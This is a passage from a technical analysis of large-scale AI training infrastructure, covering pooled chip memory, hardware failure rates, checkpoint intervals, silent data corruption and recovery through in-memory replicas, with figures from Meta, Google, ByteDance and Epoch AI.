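Copying also slows training in ways that link speeds do not reflect. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with standard FSDP, rearranging data in memory before and after the exchanges took 6.4 percent of the time. The exchanges also occupied parts of the chip that do arithmetic, and slowed one matrix multiplication running at the same time by 69 percent. Their alternative uses Nvidia's switches within a server and the network adapters between servers, and writes each piece of data directly to its final address. On 64 GPUs, it shortened training steps by up to 27 percent. The gain shrinks as each chip gets more text, because arithmetic then takes up more of each step.

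### How much memory current systems pool

The table below covers systems whose chips share a scale-up network. The figures for the GB200 rack and for CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's 2025 system, come from Rahman. Those for the TPU 8t come from Google, and those for the Ascend 960 come from TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The last column is the memory divided by 16 bytes. It is an upper limit because it leaves no room for activations.

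| System | Chips | Pooled memory | Largest dense model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 13.8 TB | 0.9 trillion |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1.3 trillion |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 TB | 3 trillion |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 1,024 | 98 TB | 6 trillion |
| Huawei Ascend 960 system (chip due in early 2027) | 4,096 | 1,000 TB | 60 trillion |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 2,000 TB | 125 trillion |

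Announcements are a poor guide to these numbers. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) promised an Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips of 144 GB each, or 1,152 TB in total. Huawei's product page lists at most 1,024 chips of 96 GB each, about a twelfth of that memory. Xu also planned an Ascend 960 system with 15,488 chips, nearly four times as many as in the version Huawei presented in September 2026.

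None of these figures is an absolute limit on model size, because the chips can keep part of the training state elsewhere. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) describes fitting a model with 1 trillion parameters on a single server whose 16 GPUs had only half a terabyte of memory in total. Most of the state was kept in the server's ordinary memory and flash drives. Even at peak speed, though, that server would need almost 2,000 years to complete the example run.

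Newer hardware makes this overflow more practical. A Vera Rubin rack has up to 54 TB of memory attached to its general-purpose processors, which are linked to the GPUs at 65 TB/s. If that memory held the optimiser state, which takes 12 bytes per parameter, the rack could hold a dense model of about 4.5 trillion parameters. The GPUs use the optimiser state only once per step, and reading and rewriting it would take a few seconds.

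### Mixture-of-experts models and smaller number formats

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token but has to store all of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes 10.7 TB, while a dense model with the same arithmetic per token would need 0.6 TB. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) gives about 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, a more recent Chinese model that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Holding its 45 TB training state would take 560 H100s or three Vera Rubin racks.

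For a given amount of computation, these models need much more memory than dense ones. Wang and colleagues point out that full sharding also suits them less well, because the chips would have to move all the stored weights but compute with only a few of them. Expert parallelism avoids this by moving activations instead of weights, but it needs fast links.

Smaller number formats save less memory than their size suggests. DeepSeek's engineers did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and in tests on two smaller models the error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit training. But they kept the master copy and the gradients at 32 bits and reduced Adam's two averages only to 16. If the working weights take one byte, the total is 1 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 13 bytes per parameter. Training the example model this way would take 13 TB, which would just fit into a GB200 rack but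 leave almost no room for activations. Halving the working weights again, to 4 bits, would save only half a byte more per parameter. The main benefits of small formats are faster arithmetic, smaller activations and less data to move.

### What a site's memory allows

One Vera Rubin rack can hold the example model's full training state, so memory alone does not require the run to use a large site. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site has about 40,000 Rubin chips, or about 180 kilowatts per rack, which is close to a thousandth of the example cluster's power draw. The 100-megawatt site has 12,000 TB of chip memory, enough for 750 copies of the training state.

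The single rack, with about 290 H100-equivalents, would need 33 years to complete the example run at 40 percent of peak speed. Finishing in 35 days would take around 350 racks, but each could hold its own replica of the model and would exchange only gradients with the others. Holding a replica in memory therefore requires one or a few racks in one place, and the computing power needed determines how many such groups the run takes.

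Memory does limit what much smaller sites can train. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB in total, enough for a dense model of at most 80 billion parameters. An operator with many sites of this size could train a copy of such a model at each and combine the results. But using the example run's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train an 80-billion-parameter model would take 250 trillion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter, compared with the usual rule of 20. Rahman notes that developers like to overtrain somewhat because a smaller model is cheaper to run. But at this ratio, a larger model would reach the same quality with much less computation.

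Alternatively, the operator could split the larger model across sites. The example model's 16 TB would fill 13 such sites, each holding a few layers. At 60 kB of activations per token, a 100 Mbit/s internet connection carries about 200 tokens per second from one site to the next. The 208 chips could process 14,000 tokens per second, so they would be idle more than 98 percent of the time unless the operator compressed the activations heavily. Full sharding would be far worse, because twice in every step each site would have to fetch the 1.8 TB of weights it lacks, taking 41 hours each time. Low-communication training solves neither problem, because it reduces only the traffic between replicas, not within them. Rahman wants registration rules to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed because the size of the model it can train depends on local memory.

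## Estimating how often hardware fails and how often to save

Copies of the training state in other chips' memory are worth having only if recovering from disks loses a lot of training time. The loss depends on how often the hardware fails and how long saves and restarts take. Few developers publish these figures, and most of the public ones come from Meta.

### What fails, and how often

The best-documented large run is still Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, which matches the example run's rate per chip. Salpekar and colleagues give a similar breakdown of 678 interruptions in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

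| Cause | Llama 3.1 | Later Meta job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (in the later job, faulty GPU arithmetic) | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| The GPU's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Timeouts in exchanges between chips | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption (in the later job, with other numerical errors) | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
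| Devices on the server's internal links (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Everything else | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |

(The Llama 3 paper prints 30.1 percent for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35 percent. With that correction, GPUs and their memory caused 64 percent of the interruptions, not 58.7.)

Meta's engineers made faulty GPU arithmetic much rarer by fixing specific faults and quickly isolating GPUs that misbehaved. Other problems then took its place, including a firmware bug that left flash drives unable to accept new data. The later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, clearly better than Llama 3.1's rate. The same paper's estimate for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes. That is almost three times as many failures per GPU-hour, so the estimate can't be a simple extrapolation from this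 job.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) studied two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 A100s, where researchers run jobs of every size. The data cover 11 months, 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. On the larger cluster, failures attributed to hardware or infrastructure hit 0.2 percent of jobs, but these jobs accounted for 18.7 percent of the running time, because a large job has more parts that can fail. The last column below is the job size multiplied by the time between failures.

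| Job size | Average time to failure | Basis | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | 47.7 days | measured | 9,200 |
| 1,024 GPUs | 7.9 hours | measured | 8,100 |
| 16,384 GPUs | 1.8 hours | projected | 29,000 |
| 131,072 GPUs | 14 minutes | projected | 30,000 |

If failures grew in proportion to the number of chips, the last column would be constant. The projections use the larger cluster's overall rate for jobs of more than 128 GPUs, which is 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 1,024 GPUs would run for 29 hours between failures, compared with the measured 7.9. Kokolis and colleagues also give about ten hours for jobs on 4,000 GPUs, which fits the projections much better, so the two measured figures probably overstate how often large runs fail. The smaller cluster had only 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day, or one per 82,000 GPU-hours. Kokolis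 and colleagues suggest that this cluster's work, mainly on computer vision, may be easier on the hardware.

Lee and colleagues report 47,000 GPU-hours per failure for 2026, which falls between these figures. Without the two doubtful measurements, the range is 30,000 to 83,000 GPU-hours, or one failure every 18 to 50 minutes on 100,000 chips. The example run's half hour is well within that range. However, all the figures come from one company, and some include software bugs while others include only infrastructure failures.

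How often a training run stops depends on how many chips must work at the same time, not on where they are. If 100,000 chips spread across ten sites trained one model in lockstep, they would stop as often as 100,000 chips on one site. Frequent failure is therefore a reason to build a large site only if a single site recovers faster.

### The best interval between checkpoints

An operator who saves often spends a lot of time saving. One who saves rarely has to repeat a lot of work after each failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* works out the best compromise. Let c be the time for which a save stops training, t the interval between saves, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate per chip. Saving takes up a share c/t of the time. Failures occur at the rate gλ, and since each is equally likely to come at any point between two saves, it destroys t/2 of work on average.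 The share of time lost is

$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{g\lambda t}{2}$$

The first term shrinks as t grows and the second one rises. The minimum is where the slope is zero:

$$-\frac{c}{t^2} + \frac{g\lambda}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{g\lambda}}$$

At this interval the two terms are equal, and the total loss is √(2cgλ). Epoch AI derived the formula for the interval and then found that J. W. Young had published it in 1974.

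For Llama 3.1, Epoch AI assumes that a save contains three 4-byte numbers for each of the 405 billion parameters, or 4.86 TB. Meta's storage system, with 7,500 servers full of flash drives, could write 2 TB/s continuously, so a save would take 2.43 seconds. With a failure about every three hours, the best interval is

$$t = \sqrt{2 \times 2.43\ \text{s} \times 11{,}000\ \text{s}} \approx 231\ \text{s}$$

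or just under four minutes, and the loss is 2.1 percent. These are calculated values, not Meta's records of how often it saved.

In the example run, a checkpoint needs only the optimiser state, at 12 bytes per parameter, because the chips can recreate the 16-bit weights from it and compute new gradients at every step. The same storage system would write the resulting 12 TB in 6 seconds. With 1,800 seconds between failures, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 6 × 1,800) = 147 seconds, and the loss is 8.2 percent.

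| Save every | Time spent saving | Work repeated | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| 2.4 minutes | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 minutes | 2.0% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 16.7% | 17.7% |

The operator does not need to know the failure rate precisely, because the time lost changes little near the best interval between saves. An operator who thinks failures are half as frequent as they are will save too rarely, but will lose only 6 percent more time than necessary (8.7 percent of the time instead of 8.2).

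Large errors are another matter. Kokolis and colleagues found that large jobs on the research clusters typically saved once an hour. For the example run that would be disastrous, because an hour is twice the average time between failures, and most attempts to get from one save to the next would fail. The simple formula no longer holds here, since it assumes at most one failure per interval. Epoch AI's appendix gives a version that allows for repeated failures, in which the run takes

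$$\frac{e^{g\lambda t} - 1}{g\lambda t} + \frac{c}{t}$$

times as long as it would without failures or saving. For hourly saves this comes to 3.2, so 35 days of training would take almost four months. At 2.4 minutes the two versions agree to within a fifth of a percentage point.

The loss depends on the square root of the save time, so saving has to be four times as fast to halve the loss. Meta's storage could reach 7 TB/s in short bursts. If every save ran at that speed, the example run would lose 4.4 percent instead of 8.2 percent. A save on Meta's research clusters took about five minutes, and at that speed the example run would take more than 50 percent longer, even with the best interval between saves.

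### What a restart costs

The formula so far assumes that training resumes the moment a chip fails. In practice the system must notice the failure, find a replacement, reconnect the chips and load the last checkpoint. If this takes a time r, each failure costs r on top of the repeated work, and the loss becomes

$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + g\lambda\left(\frac{t}{2} + r\right)$$

The best interval between saves does not change, because the new term gλr does not depend on how often the operator saves. With a five-minute restart and a failure every 30 minutes, this term is 5/30, or 17 percent. That is twice the loss from saving and repeated work combined, and it brings the total loss to about 25 percent.

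Kokolis and colleagues give a slightly more careful estimate, which for a job that never has to queue for chips is

$$\text{goodput} \approx \frac{1 - g\lambda\left(r + t/2\right)}{1 + c/t}$$

When they compared their model with real jobs on the two clusters, it agreed fairly well, although the largest jobs did better than predicted because they waited less time for chips. For the example run, which would last 35 days without interruptions, it gives these results:

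| Restart time | Goodput | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 38 days |
| 1 minute | 89% | 39 days |
| 5 minutes | 76% | 46 days |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 58 days |

The last row is the least reliable, because the estimate assumes that restarts are much shorter than the time between failures.

Five minutes is optimistic for a cluster of this size. Epoch AI gets about that figure for Llama 3.1 by assuming that each of the 128 replicas reads the whole 4.86 TB checkpoint from storage, at a combined 2 TB/s. At that speed, the example run's 97 replicas would need almost ten minutes to read 12 TB each. They could avoid most of this wait if one replica read the checkpoint and sent it to the others over the cluster's network. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) puts the wait for healthy machines at ten minutes or more when a run cannot continue without the failed ones. Kokolis and colleagues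 assume 5 to 20 minutes for the research clusters.

Reading the checkpoint is only part of the work. Salpekar and colleagues measured the stages of a restart at several cluster sizes:

- Requesting a whole new set of GPUs from Meta's internal cloud took up to five minutes, most of which the engineers saved by keeping a few spare GPUs ready.
- Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with Meta's own faster software.
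- The first step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software had to compile code and load the next batches of text.
- Starting the programs and loading the checkpoint took about as long on a large cluster as on a smaller one.

Larger clusters therefore lose more of their time to restarts, because they fail more often and each restart takes longer. The share of time spent on saving and repeated work grows only with the square root of the number of chips. If each save takes 6 seconds and each restart takes five minutes, restarts take more time than saving and repeated work combined above about 24,000 chips. Even so, Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on effective training, and Llama 3.1's training spent more than 90 percent.

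The omission also affects the most-quoted conclusion from Epoch AI's formula. With Llama 3.1's save time of 2.5 seconds, Epoch AI estimates that failures would overwhelm a run only at around 70 million GPUs, when the average time between failures falls to the time a save takes. But if each restart took five minutes, the average time between failures would fall to the restart time at 600,000 GPUs, less than a hundredth as many. The claim in Epoch AI's title is still defensible, because its argument relies on spare machines that read the training state from other chips' memory, which would make restarts much shorter. But storage fast enough for frequent saves is not enough by itself.

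### Where the assumptions fail

All these formulas treat failures as independent and equally likely at any time, but on Meta's larger research cluster, the monthly average varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a small number of servers with bad network links raised the rate again in the summer of 2024. At these rates, the example cluster's 12,500 servers would have a failure every 46 minutes in the best month and every seven minutes in the worst. With five-minute restarts, the run would make little progress in the worst month, regardless of the yearly average.

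Some servers also fail repeatedly. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 of these servers, which they call lemon nodes, on the two clusters. On the larger cluster, they made up 1.2 percent of the servers but were used in 13 percent of each day's jobs. Removing them cut the share of large jobs (512 GPUs or more) that failed from 14 to 4 percent. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times. The average failure rate therefore depends partly on how well the operator maintains the cluster.

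Failures that come in groups can also do less damage than the formula predicts. If a power fault stops 500 chips at once, the run restarts once, not 500 times.

The second assumption is that training stops throughout a save. With asynchronous saving, it stops only while the chips copy their state into their servers' ordinary memory, then continues while the servers write the copy to storage. If one replica saves on behalf of all, each of its 1,024 chips must copy about 12 GB. Salpekar and colleagues report that moving 1 GB between a server's memory and a GPU takes about 60 milliseconds, so the pause would last 0.7 seconds instead of 6. The best interval between saves drops to 50 seconds and the loss to 2.8 percent. About 0.3 percent more is lost because a copy can't be used after a crash until all of it has reached storage, which still takes 6 seconds.

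Asynchronous saving thus removes more than half of the 8 percent. It doesn't affect the 17 percent for restarts, which an operator can reduce only by recovering faster, for instance from in-memory copies, or by letting the rest of the cluster keep running.

### Errors that no crash announces

A chip can also fail without stopping. In silent data corruption, a faulty processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), from Meta, describes a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1³ as 0 instead of 1. Software on that machine used such results as file sizes, so it silently truncated files. Error-correcting codes detect most damage to stored numbers, but they do not check whether the arithmetic was right.

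Meta blamed this kind of fault for six of Llama 3.1's interruptions, or one per 3.5 million chip-hours. At that rate, the example cluster would have one about every 35 hours. Google estimated one every week or two while it trained the first Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *LLM-PRISM* adds that training works chips hard enough that it can expose defects factory tests miss. These counts include only the errors that somebody noticed.

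In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on each of 15 servers that a cloud company had taken out of service because of silent errors and, in parallel, on a healthy server. They made every calculation run in a fixed order, so any difference had to come from the fault. In pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from general text, the loss (the measure of prediction error that engineers watch) was the same on all the servers, but the weights drifted apart. In most cases the faulty servers produced models that were different but no worse, much as if the training data had been shuffled differently.

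But when the researchers trained an existing model further on specific tasks, the loss jumped on some of the faulty servers. Training recovered if this happened midway, but on one server it happened near the end, and the finished model got every question in one test wrong. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because each model trained entirely on a faulty server, whereas a single bad replica in the example run contributes only one 97th of the summed gradient.

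Averaging dilutes small errors but not enormous ones. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped in value by more than ten million. A corrupted gradient also changes all the copies of the model in the same way, so comparing their weights afterwards doesn't reveal the error. An operator who finds the error late must go back to a checkpoint from before it occurred. After an ordinary crash, the example run repeats 73 seconds of work on average. If a silent error stays hidden for eight hours, the run must repeat about eight hours of work, nearly 400 times as much, and more if the operator hasn't kept a checkpoint from just before the error.

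Monitoring the loss does not catch every error. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits at different points in two small models. The errors that did the most lasting damage barely changed the loss when they occurred. They were in the numbers that determine which earlier words the model pays attention to. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Xia and colleagues therefore calculate the sensitive part twice and only monitor the rest of the forward pass. Their complete method, which also protects the gradients, slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent on models with about a billion parameters or fewer. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It looks for suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step when one appears.

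Google used a similar method at full scale when training Gemini 2.5. Its system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared each chip's checksums (short fingerprints of its intermediate results) from both attempts. A working chip gives exactly the same result both times, so a mismatch identifies the faulty one. The system repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of the repeats exposed a real hardware error. At those rates, the example run's 300,000 steps would include about 750 repeats and 45 real errors. Engineers could remove a faulty chip within minutes, whereas finding one had sometimes taken many hours on earlier runs.

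Without such a system, the search is slow. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one silent error. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions in this category to seven servers, but individual investigations took between several hours and several days. The team now runs the same short piece of training on many servers and looks for any server whose result differs.

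Ma and colleagues also tried adding checksums to each matrix multiplication, which would have taken less computation than repeating work, but the checksums did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest adding a shadow replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step and compares the gradients. For the example run, this would take 1,024 more chips, about 1 percent of the cluster, and would check every replica once every 97 steps, or roughly every 16 minutes.

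All the methods that compare repeated calculations require working chips to give bit-for-bit identical results. One operator with uniform hardware and software can arrange this even across several sites, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data centre. This would be much harder in decentralised training on a mixture of chips from different owners, because different chips round differently, so a small mismatch would no longer prove a fault.

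## Recovering from a failure without going back to disk

When a server fails, the cluster loses only a small part of the training state, which in the example run is about 94 GB of optimiser state out of 12 TB, held on the server's eight chips. Recovery from durable storage is slow because every replica must read the whole checkpoint and all the chips must repeat the work done since the last save. But a copy of the lost data may still be in the memory of other chips. Epoch AI describes two ways to ensure this: relying on the other replicas, or storing each chip's state on several other chips.

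### Where the lost state comes from

All replicas hold the same numbers after every step, so the matching chips in another replica can supply whatever a failed chip held. The example run has 97 replicas, so it has 97 copies of the training state as a by-product of training. At 12 TB each, they take up 1,164 TB, or 15 percent of the 8,000 TB of memory on the cluster's chips. An operator who needs that memory can shard the optimiser state across all the replicas so that each number exists only once, but then no other replica can replace what a failed chip held. Epoch AI adds that operators sometimes change the division of work during a run, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, which makes it harder to guarantee that every piece has a duplicate.

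The alternative is to make copies on purpose. Each chip sends its part of the state to several others, which keep it until the next save. Epoch AI assumes four copies. For the example run they take 48 TB, or 0.6 percent of the chips' memory, and sending them takes

$$\frac{48\ \text{TB}}{100{,}000 \times 50\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.01\ \text{s}$$

if all the chips share the work equally and their 400 Gbit/s links are otherwise idle. If a single replica's 1,024 chips did all the sending, it would take nearly a second.

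The copies don't have to be on the chips. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gemini*, put them in the servers' ordinary memory, which is usually larger. An Nvidia server with eight A100s, for example, has 640 GB on its GPUs and 2 TB of ordinary memory. (Their system comes from Rice University and Amazon and is unrelated to Google's Gemini models.)

### A recovery, step by step

Wang and colleagues divide the servers into small groups. Each server keeps a copy of its own state in its ordinary memory and sends further copies to the other members of its group. When a server breaks down, recovery works as follows:

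1. Every server regularly reports its health to a shared database. A coordinating program notices that one server has failed.
2. The program requests a healthy server, which takes over the failed one's position in the cluster, so the division of the model stays the same.
3. The new server fetches the missing state from another member of its group.
4. All the other servers reload their own copies from their own memory, so that the whole cluster is back at the same step.
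5. Training resumes from that step.

If only the software crashed, no hardware needs replacing, and every server restarts from its own copy. If all the members of a group fail together, every server has to go back to the checkpoint on disk. The copies that survive elsewhere can't be used because they come from a later step.

In the example run, the new server would receive its 94 GB in about a quarter of a second over eight 400 Gbit/s links. Reading the checkpoint from storage would take almost ten minutes. The remaining delay comes mostly from starting programs, connecting chips and repeating lost work. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured this delay on 64 A100s, using in-memory copies and spare servers already running much of the software. Recovery still took 88 seconds, of which 35 went on set-up and loading and 53 on repeating lost work. With one failure every half hour, recoveries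 of that length would take up 5 percent of the example run's time.

Kim and colleagues' system, Leto, avoids much of this delay when the hardware still works after a crash. A separate program on each server owns the memory that holds the training state, so the state survives when the training program dies. A second copy of the training program waits on the same chips to take over. Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems tested. How often this helps depends on the cluster. Restarting on the same hardware solved 23 percent of failures in a set of large ByteDance jobs, but 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. For other failures, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints.

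### Saving more often, not less

Rahman's argument for large sites includes the claim that shared memory lets an operator save checkpoints less often. For in-memory copies the opposite is true. The best interval between saves grows with the square root of the time a save takes, so a cheaper save should come more often. In the example run, a save that takes 0.01 seconds instead of 6 cuts the interval from 147 seconds to

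$$t = \sqrt{2 \times 0.01\ \text{s} \times 1{,}800\ \text{s}} = 6\ \text{s}$$

which is less than one training step. Since the state changes only once per step, the operator should save at every step. Saving and repeated work would then take 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent when saving to storage.

Engineers who build these systems have reached the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues call a save at every step the optimal frequency, and their system saved up to eight times as often as the systems they compared it with. ByteRobust, described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, also saves at every step. It cuts each chip's state into small pieces and sends them to other servers while the network is idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a conventional save, and the total slowdown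 stayed below 0.9 percent. *Checkmate* (2025) describes a third design, in which the network sends a copy of the gradients to a separate group of ordinary servers, which apply every update and so always have a current copy of the model, with virtually no delay for the GPUs.

Only writes to durable storage become rarer, because in-memory copies handle ordinary failures and the operator needs the disks only for events that destroy all the copies. If such an event came once a month, the same formula would give one durable save every hour and a half instead of every two and a half minutes. Salpekar and colleagues write the state to storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, and use it only to restart the whole system. Rahman's claim is therefore correct for disk writes but not for checkpoints in general.

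### The chance of losing every copy

An in-memory copy is useless if the machine that holds it fails too. Epoch AI estimates how often a run would lose all M copies of some piece at once:

$$F = \frac{t_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{step}}} \cdot \frac{N}{M} \cdot (\lambda_{\text{node}}\, t_{\text{step}})^M$$

F is the expected number of such losses per run. The first fraction is the number of steps in the run, and the second is the number of groups the N machines are divided into. The last term is the probability that all M machines in one group fail during the same step, where λ_node is the failure rate of a server.

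Epoch AI's example has 1,000 GPUs, steps of 10 seconds, a run of 60 days and one failure per server every 8,000 hours. With two copies, the formula gives

$$F = 518{,}400 \times 500 \times (3.47 \times 10^{-7})^2 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or one loss in about 32,000 runs. With three copies it gives one in 1.4 × 10^11. The article prints 533 runs and 2.3 billion runs instead. Both figures are too low by a factor of 60, probably because of a slip between minutes and seconds. The slip makes in-memory copies look riskier than the formula implies, so it does not weaken the article's argument.

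A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes a lost copy is restored within one step. Finding a new server and filling its memory can take minutes, and the group has one copy fewer during that time. The table applies the formula to the example run's 12,500 servers, first with the 10-second window and then with a 10-minute one.

| Copies | Copy restored within 10 seconds | Copy restored within 10 minutes |
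|---|---|---|
| 2 | one loss in 2,700 runs | one loss in 45 runs |
| 3 | one in 9 billion | one in 2.5 million |
| 4 | one in 3 × 10^16 | one in 10^11 |

With two copies and slow replacement, the risk is noticeable, but an operator with a recent checkpoint on disk could accept it. A third copy makes the risk negligible if servers fail independently.

Servers often fail together. ByteDance's engineers plan for the failure of a network switch, which can disable 32 machines at once. If a server and the partners that hold its copies are all connected to that switch, every copy is lost, however many there are. Placement therefore matters as much as number. Wang and colleagues compared two arrangements for four servers with two copies each. In a ring, where each server sends its copy to the next, four of the six possible pairs of failures destroy some piece of the state. If the servers are instead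 grouped in pairs that hold each other's copies, only two of the six do. In larger clusters, two random failures are less likely to hit both servers in a pair. When two of 16 servers fail, recovery from memory succeeds 93 percent of the time, and for the example run's 12,500 servers it would succeed more than 99.99 percent of the time.

ByteRobust's backups also have to survive the deliberate removal of working machines. When the software can't tell which machine caused a training job to hang, it removes the whole group that shares a pipeline, typically eight machines of which only one or two are faulty. Each machine therefore keeps its backup outside all the groups it shares work with.

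Storing copies in different places on a single site doesn't protect against an event that hits the whole site. Chips and servers lose what is in their memory when the power goes off, so a site-wide power cut erases every copy held in memory. Disks in the same building keep their data through a power cut but not a fire. Epoch AI leaves fires, earthquakes, hurricanes and power cuts out of its calculation and says protection against them requires remote storage. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, likewise recommends combining in-memory copies with durable ones.

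Storing checkpoints at another site is easy. Sending the example run's 12 TB there every hour and a half takes an average of 17 Gbit/s, about a twentieth of what one chip's network link can carry. Remote checkpoints also limit what a regulator can achieve by having a site's power cut. Training at that site stops, but an operator with a recent checkpoint elsewhere can continue on any other cluster that is large enough.

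### Letting the other replicas carry on

In Wang and colleagues' system, all the servers still stop and go back to the last save together. An operator can instead drop the replica with the broken server and let the others continue. Salpekar and colleagues tried this on 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs across four buildings. Nvidia's standard communication software needs a fixed list of participants, so they wrote their own all-reduce, which lets the servers' general-purpose processors add or remove a replica while the job runs.

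When a GPU fails, the others wait up to 60 seconds before they treat it as lost. Each healthy replica then checks whether all its GPUs received the complete gradients for the current step. If they did, it applies them and moves on. If not, it discards them and repeats the step. Meanwhile the failed replica gets a new server and restarts.

By the time a failed replica is ready to rejoin, it has fallen behind the others. Suppose it stopped at step 96 and the others are about to begin step 100. While they train on that step, the returning replica copies the state from the end of step 99 out of their memory. When the replicas add up their gradients, it contributes zeros, which don't change the sum. Every replica then applies the same update, and all of them begin step 101 with identical parameters. The others don't have to pause as long as the copying takes less than one step.

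Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises the share of effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. They assume a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute repair, of which only three minutes stop the whole cluster. For the other seven, 11 of the 12 replicas keep working:

$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but its result matches the one above.) The three-minute figure is somewhat optimistic. In the experiment, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when a replica failed and lost roughly another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. The three-minute total seems to include the savings from two later fixes, which should save 90 seconds but which the team had not yet tested at full scale. Without them, the same calculation gives 72 percent.

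Each step also uses less data while a replica is missing, which might harm the model. The team could not afford to repeat a full-scale run to find out, so they trained smaller models on 256 GPUs, each on 500 billion tokens, and deliberately removed replicas during training. Even when three replicas at a time were missing for thousands of steps, the models ended up about as good as those trained without disruption. Progress fluctuated while replicas were missing, but making smaller corrections during an outage reduced the fluctuations.

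With smaller replicas, each failure loses less work. In the example run, if one of the 97 replicas is down for ten minutes in every half hour, the cluster loses 0.3 percent of its work. If the whole cluster also stopped for 30 seconds per failure, the total loss would be about 2 percent, compared with 33 percent if every failure forced the whole cluster into a ten-minute restart. But every replica has to hold the full training state, so Meta's engineers, whose model had several trillion parameters, settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved part of the optimiser state into the servers' ordinary memory.

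For its first Gemini models, Google kept redundant in-memory copies of the model state and recovered directly from an intact replica. *Gemini* (2023) reports that goodput on the largest job rose from 85 to 97 percent, although the job used far more chips than Google's earlier models had. Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour, but the system could keep training with fewer groups of chips after a failure. According to *Gemini 2.5*, each interruption then lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and the cluster ran at about 97 percent of its normal speed until the missing group returned.

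Amazon sells a similar system under the name checkpointless training. Each GPU keeps copies of its state on other GPUs, and a failed program can rejoin without restarting the whole job. On 256 GPUs, recovery took 47 seconds instead of almost five minutes. Amazon says it trained its latest Nova models this way on tens of thousands of chips, but it gives recovery times only for clusters of up to 2,304 chips.

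| System | Size of the job | Time lost per failure | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | TPU groups of 4,096 chips in several data centres | not published | 97% |
| ByteRobust | 9,600 GPUs for up to three months | 93 seconds on average for the commonest fault, once located | up to 97% |
| Amazon's system | 2,304 GPUs | under 2 minutes | above 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | TPU groups of 8,960 chips in several data centres | tens of seconds | 93% |
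| Meta's system | 98,000 GPUs | 3 minutes | 80%, calculated |

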